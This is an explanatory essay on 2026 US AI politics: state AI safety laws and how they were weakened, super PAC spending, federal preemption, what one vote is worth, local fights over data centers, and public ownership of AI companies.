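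Question wording also affects which party seems to benefit. In an NBC News poll in March 2026, 57 percent of registered voters said AI's risks outweigh its benefits and 34 percent said the opposite, according to Newsmax's *Poll* (2026). Asked which party handles AI better, 20 percent chose Republicans and 19 percent Democrats, while 57 percent said neither was doing a good job or both were about the same. A month later, the Fox News poll reported results for only the two parties, and Democrats led by 51 to 46. Most of the people who chose Democrats in that poll may have had no real preference.

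AI was also far from the main reason people voted as they did. In exit polling, 56 percent called AI and data centers "crucial" or "a major factor", according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. But in the AP poll only about a quarter called AI crucial, while nine in ten said the cost of living was a crucial or major factor. Because a voter has one ballot for all these concerns, a politician who ignores her views on AI can still win her vote by promising lower prices.

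### Three state laws that became weaker

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the best-known AI safety bill, SB 1047, in California in 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and aimed to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. Developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. After Wiener amended it, Anthropic wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

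Polls on SB 1047 show how much wording can change the answers. In surveys paid for by supporters, more than three quarters of respondents backed the bill or its main requirement. In a poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, 28 percent did, after the pollsters told respondents that small startups might face fines of tens of millions of dollars and that companies might leave the state. The legislature passed the bill easily. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, arguing that it singled out large models instead of risky uses.

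Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Wiener used their report to write a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. It drops the vetoed bill's audits and shutdown requirement. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

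In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores wrote the RAISE Act with state senator Andrew Gounardes. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of disaster. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with language based on California's SB 53. The new text dropped the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. New York kept a stricter deadline for reporting incidents than California, 72 hours instead of 15 days.

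Colorado's 2024 law, which Manny Rutinel co-sponsored in the state House, would have required companies to assess the risk of discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, and the US Justice Department joined the suit (Mondaq, *Colorado AI Law In Flux*, 2026). The state agreed not to enforce the law for the time being, so no judge decided whether it was constitutional. In May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires companies to tell people when AI helps make such decisions. The bill's chief sponsor in the state Senate, Robert Rodriguez, said he had been "maybe a little bit ahead of my time" (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

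| Legislator | Original proposal | Law now on the books | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Wiener, California | Safety plans, audits, ability to shut models down | Published plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Won a US House seat |
| Alex Bores, New York | Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks | Close to California's law | Lost his primary |
| Manny Rutinel, Colorado | Risk assessments to prevent discrimination | Notice to people affected | Won a US House seat |

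The laws lost their strongest parts after legislatures had passed the first versions, when a governor could still refuse to sign or a company could sue. Few voters follow a bill that closely, but companies employ people to do it. This doesn't show that voters got less than they wanted. Some consumer advocates also criticized Colorado's first law, and a person who tells a pollster that she favors careful AI development may or may not want audits.

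Wiener probably changed more than either of the others. California's law became the model for New York's, and a bill in Congress now covers the same subjects. Another legislator might have written something similar after a few years, but Wiener kept going after a veto. The legislature was unlikely to override it, since it had not overridden one in more than four decades. Newsom's influence was at least as large, because he alone decided which version to sign into law.

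### The money for and against Alex Bores

In 2026 Bores ran for an open congressional seat in Manhattan, and two networks of super PACs fought over him. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its largest donors. Public First wants stricter rules. Its main organization has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Anthropic gave at least some of that money on the condition that it not be spent on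 elections, according to HR NEWS (2026), which relies on reporting by The Intercept.

Estimates of the spending against Bores range from $8 million to $8.2 million, a difference that may be due to rounding. NDTV Profit and Stan put the spending in his favor at about $15 million, while HR NEWS gives $13.2 million, based on election filings. The larger figure may include costs that the filings don't assign to Bores, but none of the three outlets explains the difference. By either count, AI-linked groups spent at least 1.6 times as much for him as against him.

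Bores lost the June primary anyway, with 35 percent of the vote to Micah Lasher's 39.1 percent when 85 percent had been counted. Lasher had the support of the governor, the retiring congressman and former mayor Michael Bloomberg, who also backed a super PAC that spent $10 million on Lasher. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters who wanted strict AI rules could choose either man. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether money can defeat public opinion on AI.

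The attack may even have helped Bores, who "wasn't even close to frontrunner status" when Leading the Future chose him as its first target, according to *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025). But the network also wanted to frighten other lawmakers, and election results can't show whether fear kept them from writing bills.

Brockman withdrew a planned gift of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected, NDTV Profit reports, and the investor Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, said he would not give again. OpenAI's employees could influence Brockman because the company needed them. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

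### Why 41 wins out of 48 prove little

Both networks claimed success in November. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed won, or 85 percent, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit published the count. Public First spent more than $63 million by its own figures, and 10 of its 17 candidates won, or 59 percent. The writer Molly White's tracker shows a lower total of $79 million for AI super PACs, but it covers only House and Senate races. Leading the Future also spent over $2 million on the Florida governor's race, and both networks presumably had other expenses.

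A political network can easily get a high win rate by backing candidates who would have won anyway. Suppose a network supports 40 candidates who each have a 97 percent chance of winning and 8 who each have a 50 percent chance. Even if its money changes nothing, it can expect about 43 of the 48 to win. Leading the Future did slightly worse than that. The split between safe and close races in this example is invented, but Leading the Future did spend most of its general-election money on safe seats, and most of its candidates in competitive races lost.

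The donors look less successful when measured by money than by seats. White's *Election results* combines AI and crypto money in its figures for primaries, which cover 88 seats. The donors got the result they wanted in 80 of them, or 91 percent, but only 72 percent of their money went to the winning side, because they won more often in races where they spent less.

Campaign money can make a difference even in a district that one party always wins, because that party's primary decides who goes to Congress and few people vote in primaries. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* lists three reliably Republican districts where Leading the Future planned to spend $1.5 million for this reason. Experiments support the strategy. In 2018, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and found that campaign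 contact changed some minds in primaries, where voters can't simply follow their party, but on average changed hardly anyone's choice in general elections.

Donors also can't rely on gratitude from the candidates they support. Leading the Future's candidate for governor of Florida, Byron Donalds, endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. The group also supported Aaron Flint in Montana, for one of the "reliably Republican" seats, but he lost in November.

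The national swing toward Democrats explains more of the results than either AI network's spending. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and took the Senate by 56 to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most Republicans backed by either network lost in the closest races, so party must have mattered more than a candidate's position on AI rules. Senator Darline Graham lost in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points, even though Leading the Future and an allied group spent $4.8 million supporting her. Data centers hurt some Republicans, but most voters in the AP poll blamed Trump's policies for rising prices.

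Rutinel's victory also has ordinary explanations. He won by 15 points, according to KUNC's *Rutinel ousts Evans in decisive 8th District win* (2026), in a seat Republicans had taken by less than one point in 2024. In the primary, groups that work to elect Latinos spent $3 million supporting him in a district where about 40 percent of residents are Latino. A super PAC funded by Chris Larsen, a tech investor who favors AI regulation, added $980,000, according to The Colorado Sun's *Manny Rutinel defeats Shannon Bird in Democratic primary* (2026). Rutinel made his record on AI laws central to his campaign and won, so it probably didn't hurt him.

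Wiener ran against another Democrat, Connie Chan. He led 55 to 44 percent when she conceded, with 57 percent of the vote counted, according to KTVU's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Public First had given $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener. Nancy Pelosi, who had held the seat for almost 40 years and had opposed SB 1047, endorsed Chan. But Wiener was just as well known for his work on housing and transgender rights as for his work on AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026). The victories of Wiener and Rutinel are evidence that a politician can write a strict AI bill and still win, even if AI won them few votes.

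### Attempts to override the states

While states passed AI laws, Congress repeatedly considered blocking them. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Republicans tried again that November, Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025), but that attempt also failed. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

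The industry has a reasonable argument for a national standard. Matt Schruers, who leads a trade group of tech companies, gives the example of online safety laws that require a website to check users' ages but restrict the personal data it may collect for that purpose. Companies that operate in all 50 states could face many such conflicts, and small ones would be least able to afford dealing with them. But a national standard can be strict or lax, and the first proposals would have removed state rules without putting much in their place.

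An executive order can't repeal a state law, but it can make a state reluctant to pass or defend one. Colorado rewrote its law before any court had ruled on it. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican and former Google sales manager, proposed a bill requiring AI companies to publish safety plans and report incidents. A committee approved it without dissent. *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the White House then called it "an unfixable bill" in a letter to the state Senate's leader, and that it did not advance. Four months later, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5 percent of the vote. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he now plans to bring the bill back.

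The clearest sign that the November elections affected AI policy is a change to the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July. The bill would have stopped states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. On November 19 the Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Her party will control the House from January, so she may proceed without her Republican co-author.

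Such a bill would be hard to pass. Most legislation needs 60 votes to proceed in the Senate, so 56 Democrats need four Republicans to join them. If Trump vetoes the bill, supporters need two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 House members and 67 senators if everyone votes. Leading the Future's spokesman mentioned the 60-vote rule in his reaction to the elections. The same obstacle had helped the states until then, because the industry needed a new federal law to override state AI laws and couldn't get one.

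Trump preferred a voluntary agreement. On September 29, 2026, he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The promised auditor goes beyond what SB 53 requires. But Trump called the accord "morally binding", and no court can enforce it. Google's promise not to build weapons was also unenforceable. The accord came five weeks before the elections, after polls had shown that voters were worried, so public opinion may have helped produce it. It also gave candidates a safety measure to cite without passing a law.

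### What one vote is worth

A single voter can estimate her influence with a simple formula:

expected effect = chance of deciding the result × size of the difference

In *What Is the Probability Your Vote Will Make a Difference?* (2012), the political scientist Andrew Gelman, the forecaster Nate Silver and the economist Aaron Edlin calculated the chance that a single vote would decide the 2008 presidential election. For each state, they multiplied the chance that the winner would need its electoral votes by the chance that the state's vote would be tied in that case. A single vote's chance of being decisive was about 1 in 60 million for the average American voter and about 1 in 10 million in the states where a vote mattered most, such as New Mexico and Virginia.

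Whether that chance is too small to bother with depends on whose benefit she counts. Suppose one candidate's AI policy would leave each of 340 million Americans $100 better off. The total would be $34 billion, and a 1 in 60 million chance of producing it is worth about $570. Her own expected gain is far less than a cent, so by this calculation voting makes sense only if she cares about other people.

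She might also be wrong about which candidate is better. If she is 60 percent confident, and a mistake would do as much harm as the right choice would do good, the value of her vote falls to a fifth, or about $113. That is still a good return on an hour in line, but it depends on the guess of $100 per person. If the difference were $1 per person, her vote would be worth about a dollar.

Votes for Congress are much more likely to be decisive. For a race that forecasters expect to be a dead heat, the chance is roughly

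0.4 ÷ (typical forecast error × number of voters)

Judging from Rutinel's lead on election night, about 213,000 people had voted in his district. If errors in the forecast margin follow a bell curve and are typically 10 percentage points, one vote in a race of that size has a 1 in 53,000 chance of deciding it when forecasters expect a tie. When they expect a 40-point lead, the chance falls to about 1 in 160 million. The curve is unreliable so far from the middle, but a vote in a safe seat clearly has almost no chance of changing who wins.

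Electing the better candidate also achieves less, because a single representative seldom determines whether a law passes. If there is a 1 in 50 chance that electing that candidate changes the law, a vote in the even race has about a 1 in 2.7 million chance of doing so. A volunteer who persuades 100 people to vote for the candidate raises that chance a hundredfold. Organizing others, or writing the bill as Wiener did, is therefore a much better use of an individual's time than worrying about their own vote.

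### Whose preferences become policy

Winning elections matters less if the winners follow the wishes of a small group. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tested whether this happens. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 in which Americans said whether they favored a proposed change in national policy, then checked whether the government adopted each change within four years. They also estimated support among people with middle incomes and those at the 90th percentile, and measured the positions of major interest groups.

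Middle-income support seemed to predict policy when considered alone. When Gilens and Page compared it with the influence of affluent people and interest groups at the same time, its effect was close to zero, while the effects of the other two remained large. The government adopted about 45 percent of the changes that four in five affluent people supported, but only about 18 percent of those that one in five of them supported.

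The main difficulty is that middle-income and affluent Americans usually want the same things. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90 percent of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle-income group 47 percent. Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that the original method could show ordinary people having almost no influence even if they had a lot, because the two groups' preferences overlap so much.

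Gilens and Page replied that ordinary people have no influence of their own if they get what they want only because richer people want it too. That is a fair point, and it matters for anyone whose interests might later diverge from those of the rich. But the rebuttals show that the data can't establish how often ordinary people get their way only for that reason. The affluent people in the study were roughly the top tenth of earners, far less rich than Andreessen or Musk. The study's questions end in 2002, before super PACs existed.

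Richer Americans are somewhat more positive about AI than others. In April 2026, 54 percent of voters with household incomes of at least $100,000 had a favorable view of it, compared with 43 percent of all voters, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*. The gap may be smaller on regulation, since majorities across the main demographic groups favored a careful approach the previous December. The companies are divided, so their positions would partly cancel out in the study's measure of where interest groups stand.

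Even when four in five Americans favored a change, the government made it only about 43 percent of the time, because US institutions make it hard to change anything. This is Gilens and Page's least disputed result and probably the most relevant here. In AI policy, inaction by Congress protects companies from new federal rules. Delay also does more harm than it would in, say, farm policy, because the technology changes every few months.

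### Voting without being needed

Retired people are the best evidence that votes can protect those who don't work. Older Americans vote in large numbers, and politicians rarely dare to cut Social Security, the public pension. In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), the political scientist Andrea Louise Campbell showed that Social Security made older people more active in politics, especially those with low incomes, who had the most to lose. When politicians threatened benefits in the 1980s, many older people wrote to Congress.

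But retired people live in a country that needs its workers, and their political strength comes partly from those workers, most of whom have parents and expect to grow old themselves. If nobody's work were needed, there would be no wage earners to pay for pensions or object to cuts. Democracies that found oil have seldom become dictatorships, which is encouraging, but they still needed people to work.

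Elections also depend on losers giving up power, and workers have sometimes forced them to. In September 2000, Slobodan Milošević lost Yugoslavia's presidential election but tried to force a runoff. Miners at Kolubara, which supplied coal for about half of Serbia's electricity, went on strike. Police sent to break the strike did little when thousands of supporters arrived. On October 5 a crowd stormed the parliament in Belgrade while most of the security forces stood aside, and Milošević conceded soon afterward. Like Iran's oil workers in 1978, the miners and the police had leverage because the government needed their work.

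A fall in the labor share would also change who can pay for campaigns. Ordinary people donate out of wages, while Musk alone spent more than $445 million on the 2026 elections. So far, that kind of money has had limited influence. According to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), about half of it went to Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races. But voters there were angry about prices and data centers, and big donors may do better when the public pays less attention.

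Thousands of state and local offices run American elections, a protection that a president can't easily remove. Anyone who wanted to ignore a result would have to persuade or replace many officials, and courts could order those officials to count the votes. This works because the officials are people who can refuse an illegal instruction. If a few AI systems took over counting votes and certifying results, whoever controlled the systems would have far fewer people to persuade. A state could require humans to keep doing this work even when machines are cheaper, and voters can ask for such a law without waiting for Congress.

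## Residents who oppose data centers

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided on local limits for data centers, the buildings where companies train and run AI. An AI company can automate its research staff, but it still needs land, electricity, cooling and permits for every data center. Residents can sometimes withhold these, whether or not anyone needs their work. Most opponents seem to worry more about electric bills, water and noise than about losing their jobs to AI. Their campaigns are therefore better evidence of how strong this kind of leverage is than of how people would use it to influence AI.

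### The approvals a developer needs

The details vary by state, but a large project usually needs most of the following:

| What the developer needs | Who decides | What a resident can do |
|---|---|---|
| A site | The owner, sometimes a county or utility | Refuse to sell, or oppose a public sale |
| Permission to build there | Planning commission, city council or county board | Testify, petition for a referendum, sue |
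| Electricity | The utility and the state regulator | Object to the contract, vote for regulators where they are elected |
| Water | A city utility, or the state for wells | Lobby the council, object to the permit |
| Air and stormwater permits | Usually a state environmental agency | Comment on the permit, sue over violations |
| Tax breaks | Local or state government | Vote the officials out, petition for a referendum |

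SpaceX wants to build a $50 billion campus in Cochise County, in rural southeastern Arizona. It would draw 6 gigawatts, enough for more homes than Arizona has. More than 200 people came to a school gym in December to discuss it, according to KJZZ's *Dozens pack into Cochise County town hall event* (2026). But the county's planning commission makes the first formal decision. A majority vote there is enough for approval unless the elected county supervisors appeal, according to KJZZ's *Planned mega data center in Cochise County revealed as SpaceX's Colossus 3* (2026). The state's utility regulator must then approve the power contracts, and several state agencies review other parts of the project.

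Residents may get no hearing if the land is already zoned for the project. In neighboring Pima County, developers could build on some industrial land without a public hearing until the county paused new projects in the fall of 2026, according to KJZZ's *Pima County hears public input on proposed data center rules* (2026). Arizona's property rights laws also make it hard to refuse a project under rules written after the developer applies. Residents therefore have the most influence before a developer proposes a project, but few of them are paying attention then.

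A permit requirement also gives residents little leverage if officials don't enforce it. SpaceX installed more than 50 gas turbines in Mississippi without federal air permits to power its data centers across the border in Tennessee, KJZZ reports, citing a Reuters investigation. Mississippi officials let the company run turbines for a year without permits, and the NAACP, a civil rights group, is suing on behalf of the neighbors.

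### Project Blue

Project Blue is a 290-acre campus that Beale Infrastructure is building outside Tucson, in Pima County. In June 2025 the county's supervisors voted 3 to 2 to sell Beale the land and rezone it, so any one supervisor in the majority could have stopped the sale by voting no. County officials had signed secrecy agreements, so residents learned about the plans late. Beale then asked Tucson to annex the site, which would have given the campus city water and made it one of the water utility's largest customers. After weeks of crowded meetings, the city council unanimously refused in August 2025.

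Beale kept the site outside the city and switched to a cooling system that recirculates its water. State regulators approved its power contract that December. A year later, construction was under way and Beale expected to finish the first phase by the end of 2028, as Kunichoff reports in *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply* (2026). The owner of the project's wells has permits to pump about 31 million gallons of groundwater a year, roughly what 300 American households use. The council's refusal didn't stop Project Blue, but it probably saved a lot of water. It may also have increased the project's electricity use, since cooling with less water usually takes more power.

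Residents kept looking for other things to withhold. In July 2026, a Tucson recycling business stopped selling water to Project Blue's construction crews after a public backlash (Cree, 2026, *Tucson business halts water sales to Project Blue contractor*). This was a sacrifice for the business, but the crews could get water elsewhere and the work went on.

The campaign did more to change the rules for later projects. Pima County limited how long its agreements with developers can stay secret, but *Another secret data center* (Ferguson, 2026) found that the limit did not cover agreements the county had already signed. Draft zoning rules would confine data centers larger than 25 acres to about 2.3 percent of the county's land, and each would need two public hearings and the supervisors' approval. The county received between 1,200 and 1,500 comments on the draft, most of which simply opposed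 data centers. Its planners had asked for evidence on noise and on how far the buildings should stand from other properties. A resident who sent such evidence could plausibly have had more effect than one who added another general objection.

### How much residents have stopped

The best-known count of blocked and delayed projects comes from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs. *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of the year. The total includes both canceled projects and ones that may only start late. The engineering consultancy Exponent (2025) found that several large projects listed as "blocked" in an earlier edition had faced no local opposition. Their developers had withdrawn them and proposed something similar nearby.

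The $130 billion figure is also hard to convert into computing capacity. The totals in CommercialSearch's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?* imply that OpenAI's Stargate program costs about $50 billion per gigawatt. The price of the Cochise campus is about $8 billion per gigawatt, perhaps because it leaves out most of the chips. At those prices, the affected projects would total between 2.6 and 16 gigawatts, or about 1 to 5 percent of the 300 gigawatts that the research firm Rystad Energy gives for announced US capacity for 2027–2030.

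Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* gives a much lower count. The three projects total 2.3 gigawatts, or 6 percent of the 38 gigawatts expected to open in 2027. Both counts could be roughly right, because a town can pass a ban before any developer has shown interest, and a developer can withdraw after a hostile meeting in a town without one. Neither count includes developers who never applied because they expected a fight.

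Local governments have become more willing to restrict data centers. They passed 173 moratoriums, or temporary bans, in June 2026, up from 8 in June 2025, according to *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026). Permanent bans were still rare that summer. *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (Route Fifty, 2026) reports that the National League of Cities knew of only three when it published an admittedly incomplete list.

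Most moratoriums don't affect projects that already have their permits. Rystad Energy estimates in *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) that only 16 percent of the planned capacity it expects companies to build still needs approval. Slow construction will push nearly a third of the capacity it expects for 2027–28 past its planned year, far more than the moratoriums will.

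### The local votes of 2026

On November 3, voters favored new limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), though other counts differ by a few measures. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected extra public hearings for large industrial projects. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that about half of the measures were in Ohio, where Urbana and Hubbard approved outright bans with 76 and 77 percent of the vote.

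Many of the measures were not bans, despite headlines such as The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). Some last only 180 days. The most common type caps the power a data center may use, typically at 25 megawatts. That cap still rules out a large AI campus such as the one in Cochise County, which would need 240 times as much. But state law often protects projects that already have approval. In April, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, gave themselves a veto over future tax incentives above $10 million for data centers, but a $15 billion Stargate campus was already under construction there.

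A single vote is more likely to decide a local measure than a congressional race. If 3,000 people vote in a town and forecasters expect a tie, the formula for congressional races gives a chance of about 1 in 750. But few of these votes were close. Across all the measures, 77 percent of voters opposed data center development, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). The people who got the question onto the ballot probably made the most difference, since more than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives. Data Center Resistance, a campaign group, claims that the industry and its allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. Even if the true ratio was far lower, this spending achieved very little.

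### The Texas pause

In August 2026 Texas withheld grid connections, which data centers need more than any one town's consent. Governor Greg Abbott, who had courted the industry for years, ordered an audit of every data center waiting to connect to ERCOT, the grid that covers most of the state. *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) puts the connection requests at more than 474 gigawatts, over five times the grid's record demand. ERCOT immediately stopped approving power for data centers of 75 megawatts or more.

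The order had two large gaps. It did not cover about 50 counties outside ERCOT, including El Paso, or sites that generate all their own power, according to The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Sites with their own gas turbines still need an air permit, so on September 21 Abbott narrowed the second gap by telling the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centers. Two advocacy groups then noticed that the agency was still clearing some construction permits. The agency suspended those permits and shut down its automated filing system, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

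The threat got companies to share information. *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that before the audit, only 28 of 377 data center companies had answered a state survey on their water and power use. Once they could lose a grid connection for not answering, 93 percent of 465 projects replied to ERCOT's questions.

Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a stricter pause. Less than two weeks later, the environmental agency started issuing permits again, although ERCOT's full findings weren't due until December 10. The first permit seems to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). The separate pause on grid approvals was apparently still in force in late November (The National Law Review, *Texas Large Loads*).

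Hinojosa takes office on January 19 and can probably pause permits without the legislature. According to Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026), she needs the legislature to end the industry's tax breaks or give communities a say over projects, and Republicans still control the state Senate. If she pauses permits until new rules take effect in September 2027, Rystad Energy expects this to delay about 3 gigawatts of data center capacity. That is 2.5 percent of the 121 gigawatts the firm expects to open nationwide between 2027 and 2030, and most of the delayed capacity would still open by the end of 2030.

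The effect is so small partly because much of the 474 gigawatts was never likely to be built. Developers file requests in several places and build in only some of them. When ERCOT sorted its queue in September, it left projects totaling 302 gigawatts out of its first planning study. Higher costs may matter more than any pause. From January, Virginia will require large power users to sign 14-year contracts and post up to $1.5 million in collateral per megawatt, or as much as $1.5 billion for a 1-gigawatt campus. Speculators often can't afford that, while companies with real customers can.

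### The case for building

A data center can bring a lot of money to a poor rural county. The developer in Cochise County estimates that its project would bring in $34 million to $103 million a year in additional tax revenue, according to KJZZ's *Largest data center proposal in Arizona heads to Cochise County* (2026). The county has about 125,000 residents, so that is roughly $270 to $820 per person. At the December town hall, Melissa DiPesa, who grew up in the area and raised her children there, said that rural kids needed help and that she saw "a lot of opportunity" in the project.

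Oracle runs a huge Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. Oracle representatives say the city will collect about $30 million a year even after a tax break, and the city's sales tax revenue was up 34 percent through May. But Kern also reports that rents have risen by nearly 50 percent. Oracle promises 1,000 permanent jobs, while the Texas Tribune put the number of people needed to run the campus at about 100. Construction employs far more people, but only for a few years.

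Supporters also object that a handful of residents can block something the wider public wants. This can happen at a planning hearing, where a few dozen speakers may sway a commission. But the ballot measures usually passed by large margins, and in a Gallup poll from May, seven in ten Americans opposed data centers in their communities. A stronger objection is that people who use AI live everywhere, while only a data center's neighbors get to vote on it. Someone can want cheap AI services and still want the building in another town, and if every town reasons this way, it can't be built anywhere.

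Payments to the neighbors, like those Krier hopes AI agents will negotiate, could solve some of this. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner (2026) argues that moratoriums hurt the communities they are meant to protect, and that data centers already face heavy regulation under laws such as the Clean Air Act. SpaceX's neighbors in Mississippi might disagree that the regulation is heavy.

### When many refusals become a limit

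A town can get payments only up to what it would cost the developer to go elsewhere. If a site is worth $300 million more to the developer than the next best one, the town can ask for almost $300 million in taxes, road repairs and cheaper power before the developer leaves. If the next town has an equally good site and will accept the data center without payment, the first town can still refuse it but can't get paid for accepting it.

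Each refusal makes the remaining sites more valuable, so towns that have not yet refused can ask for more and gain more by accepting. This is the collective action problem again, and it helps explain why refused projects tend to reappear elsewhere. The AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* warns that developers may respond to a ban by moving to a neighboring state with weaker protections. In Arizona, officials in Pinal County rejected a 3-gigawatt campus called La Osa, and a different developer then proposed one twice as large in Cochise County. Countries have the same incentive to accept projects that others refuse, although US export controls on advanced chips make it harder for companies to move abroad.

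Refusals reduce the total number of data centers built only when suitable sites are scarcer than the other things companies need to build them. Suppose companies have enough chips, turbines and electricians to build 40 campuses in a year, and there are 100 suitable sites. The first 60 refusals change where the campuses go and what they cost, but companies still build 40. The 61st refusal reduces the total to 39. So far, equipment and power seem to be scarcer than sites. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) describes a February report that up to half of the world's projects due in 2026 could be late, for reasons that include power limits, shortages of grid equipment and local opposition.

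Sites could become the main limit much sooner if states, rather than towns, refuse data centers. Nine states now have a governor or governor-elect who has imposed or promised a pause, and they hold 41 percent of planned US capacity, according to Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*. Nine governors can coordinate more easily than thousands of towns. But Cleanview, which tracks energy and data center projects, expects the pauses to end once new rules are in place. Local limits also raise the value of data centers that already have permits and power, which may benefit the companies that built first and could increase the concentration of corporate power that some opponents fear.

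Residents don't need jobs to use this leverage, but they do need governments that respect their rights. A state that got most of its revenue from taxing AI would have a strong reason to overrule a town that refused a data center. Residents also lose much of their leverage once a data center is running, because officials are reluctant to shut down something that cost billions and pays for local schools. They can keep some of it through permits that expire or that limit noise and water use, but they need to get those conditions in writing before the project is approved.

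## Giving the public a share of AI companies

On November 19, 2026, Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq and raised more money than any company had before in a first sale of stock. Residents who oppose a data center can delay or bargain with its owner, but shareholders own part of whatever the company earns, whether or not anybody needs their work. Hill and Menke point out in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* that Sam Altman, Donald Trump, Senator Bernie Sanders and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who agree on very little, have all proposed a public fund that would hold shares in AI companies. To replace work, such a fund would have to give people an income they could live on and some say in what the companies do.

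### Why ownership could matter more than work

Rich people save more of their income than others and usually earn more on what they save, which could concentrate wealth until a few families own nearly everything. The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that this happens unless wars or taxes interrupt it. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel say they think Piketty was wrong about the past but is probably right about a fully automated future.

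In the past, machines needed people to run them, so a workshop gained less from a second lathe for each worker than from the first. As capital accumulated, the returns on it fell and workers became more valuable. If lathes run themselves, the second is worth as much as the first, and workers gain nothing from it.

Economists summarize this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 2, firms use about 2 percent more capital per worker when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of capital. In the standard model,

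capital income ÷ labor income = c × (capital per worker)^((σ − 1) / σ)

where c is a constant. The table assumes that capital receives 40 percent of income at the start.

| Capital per worker | Capital's share if σ = 0.5 | Capital's share if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 40% | 40% |
| 4 times as much | 14% | 57% |
| 100 times as much | 1% | 87% |
| 10,000 times as much | almost 0% | 99% |

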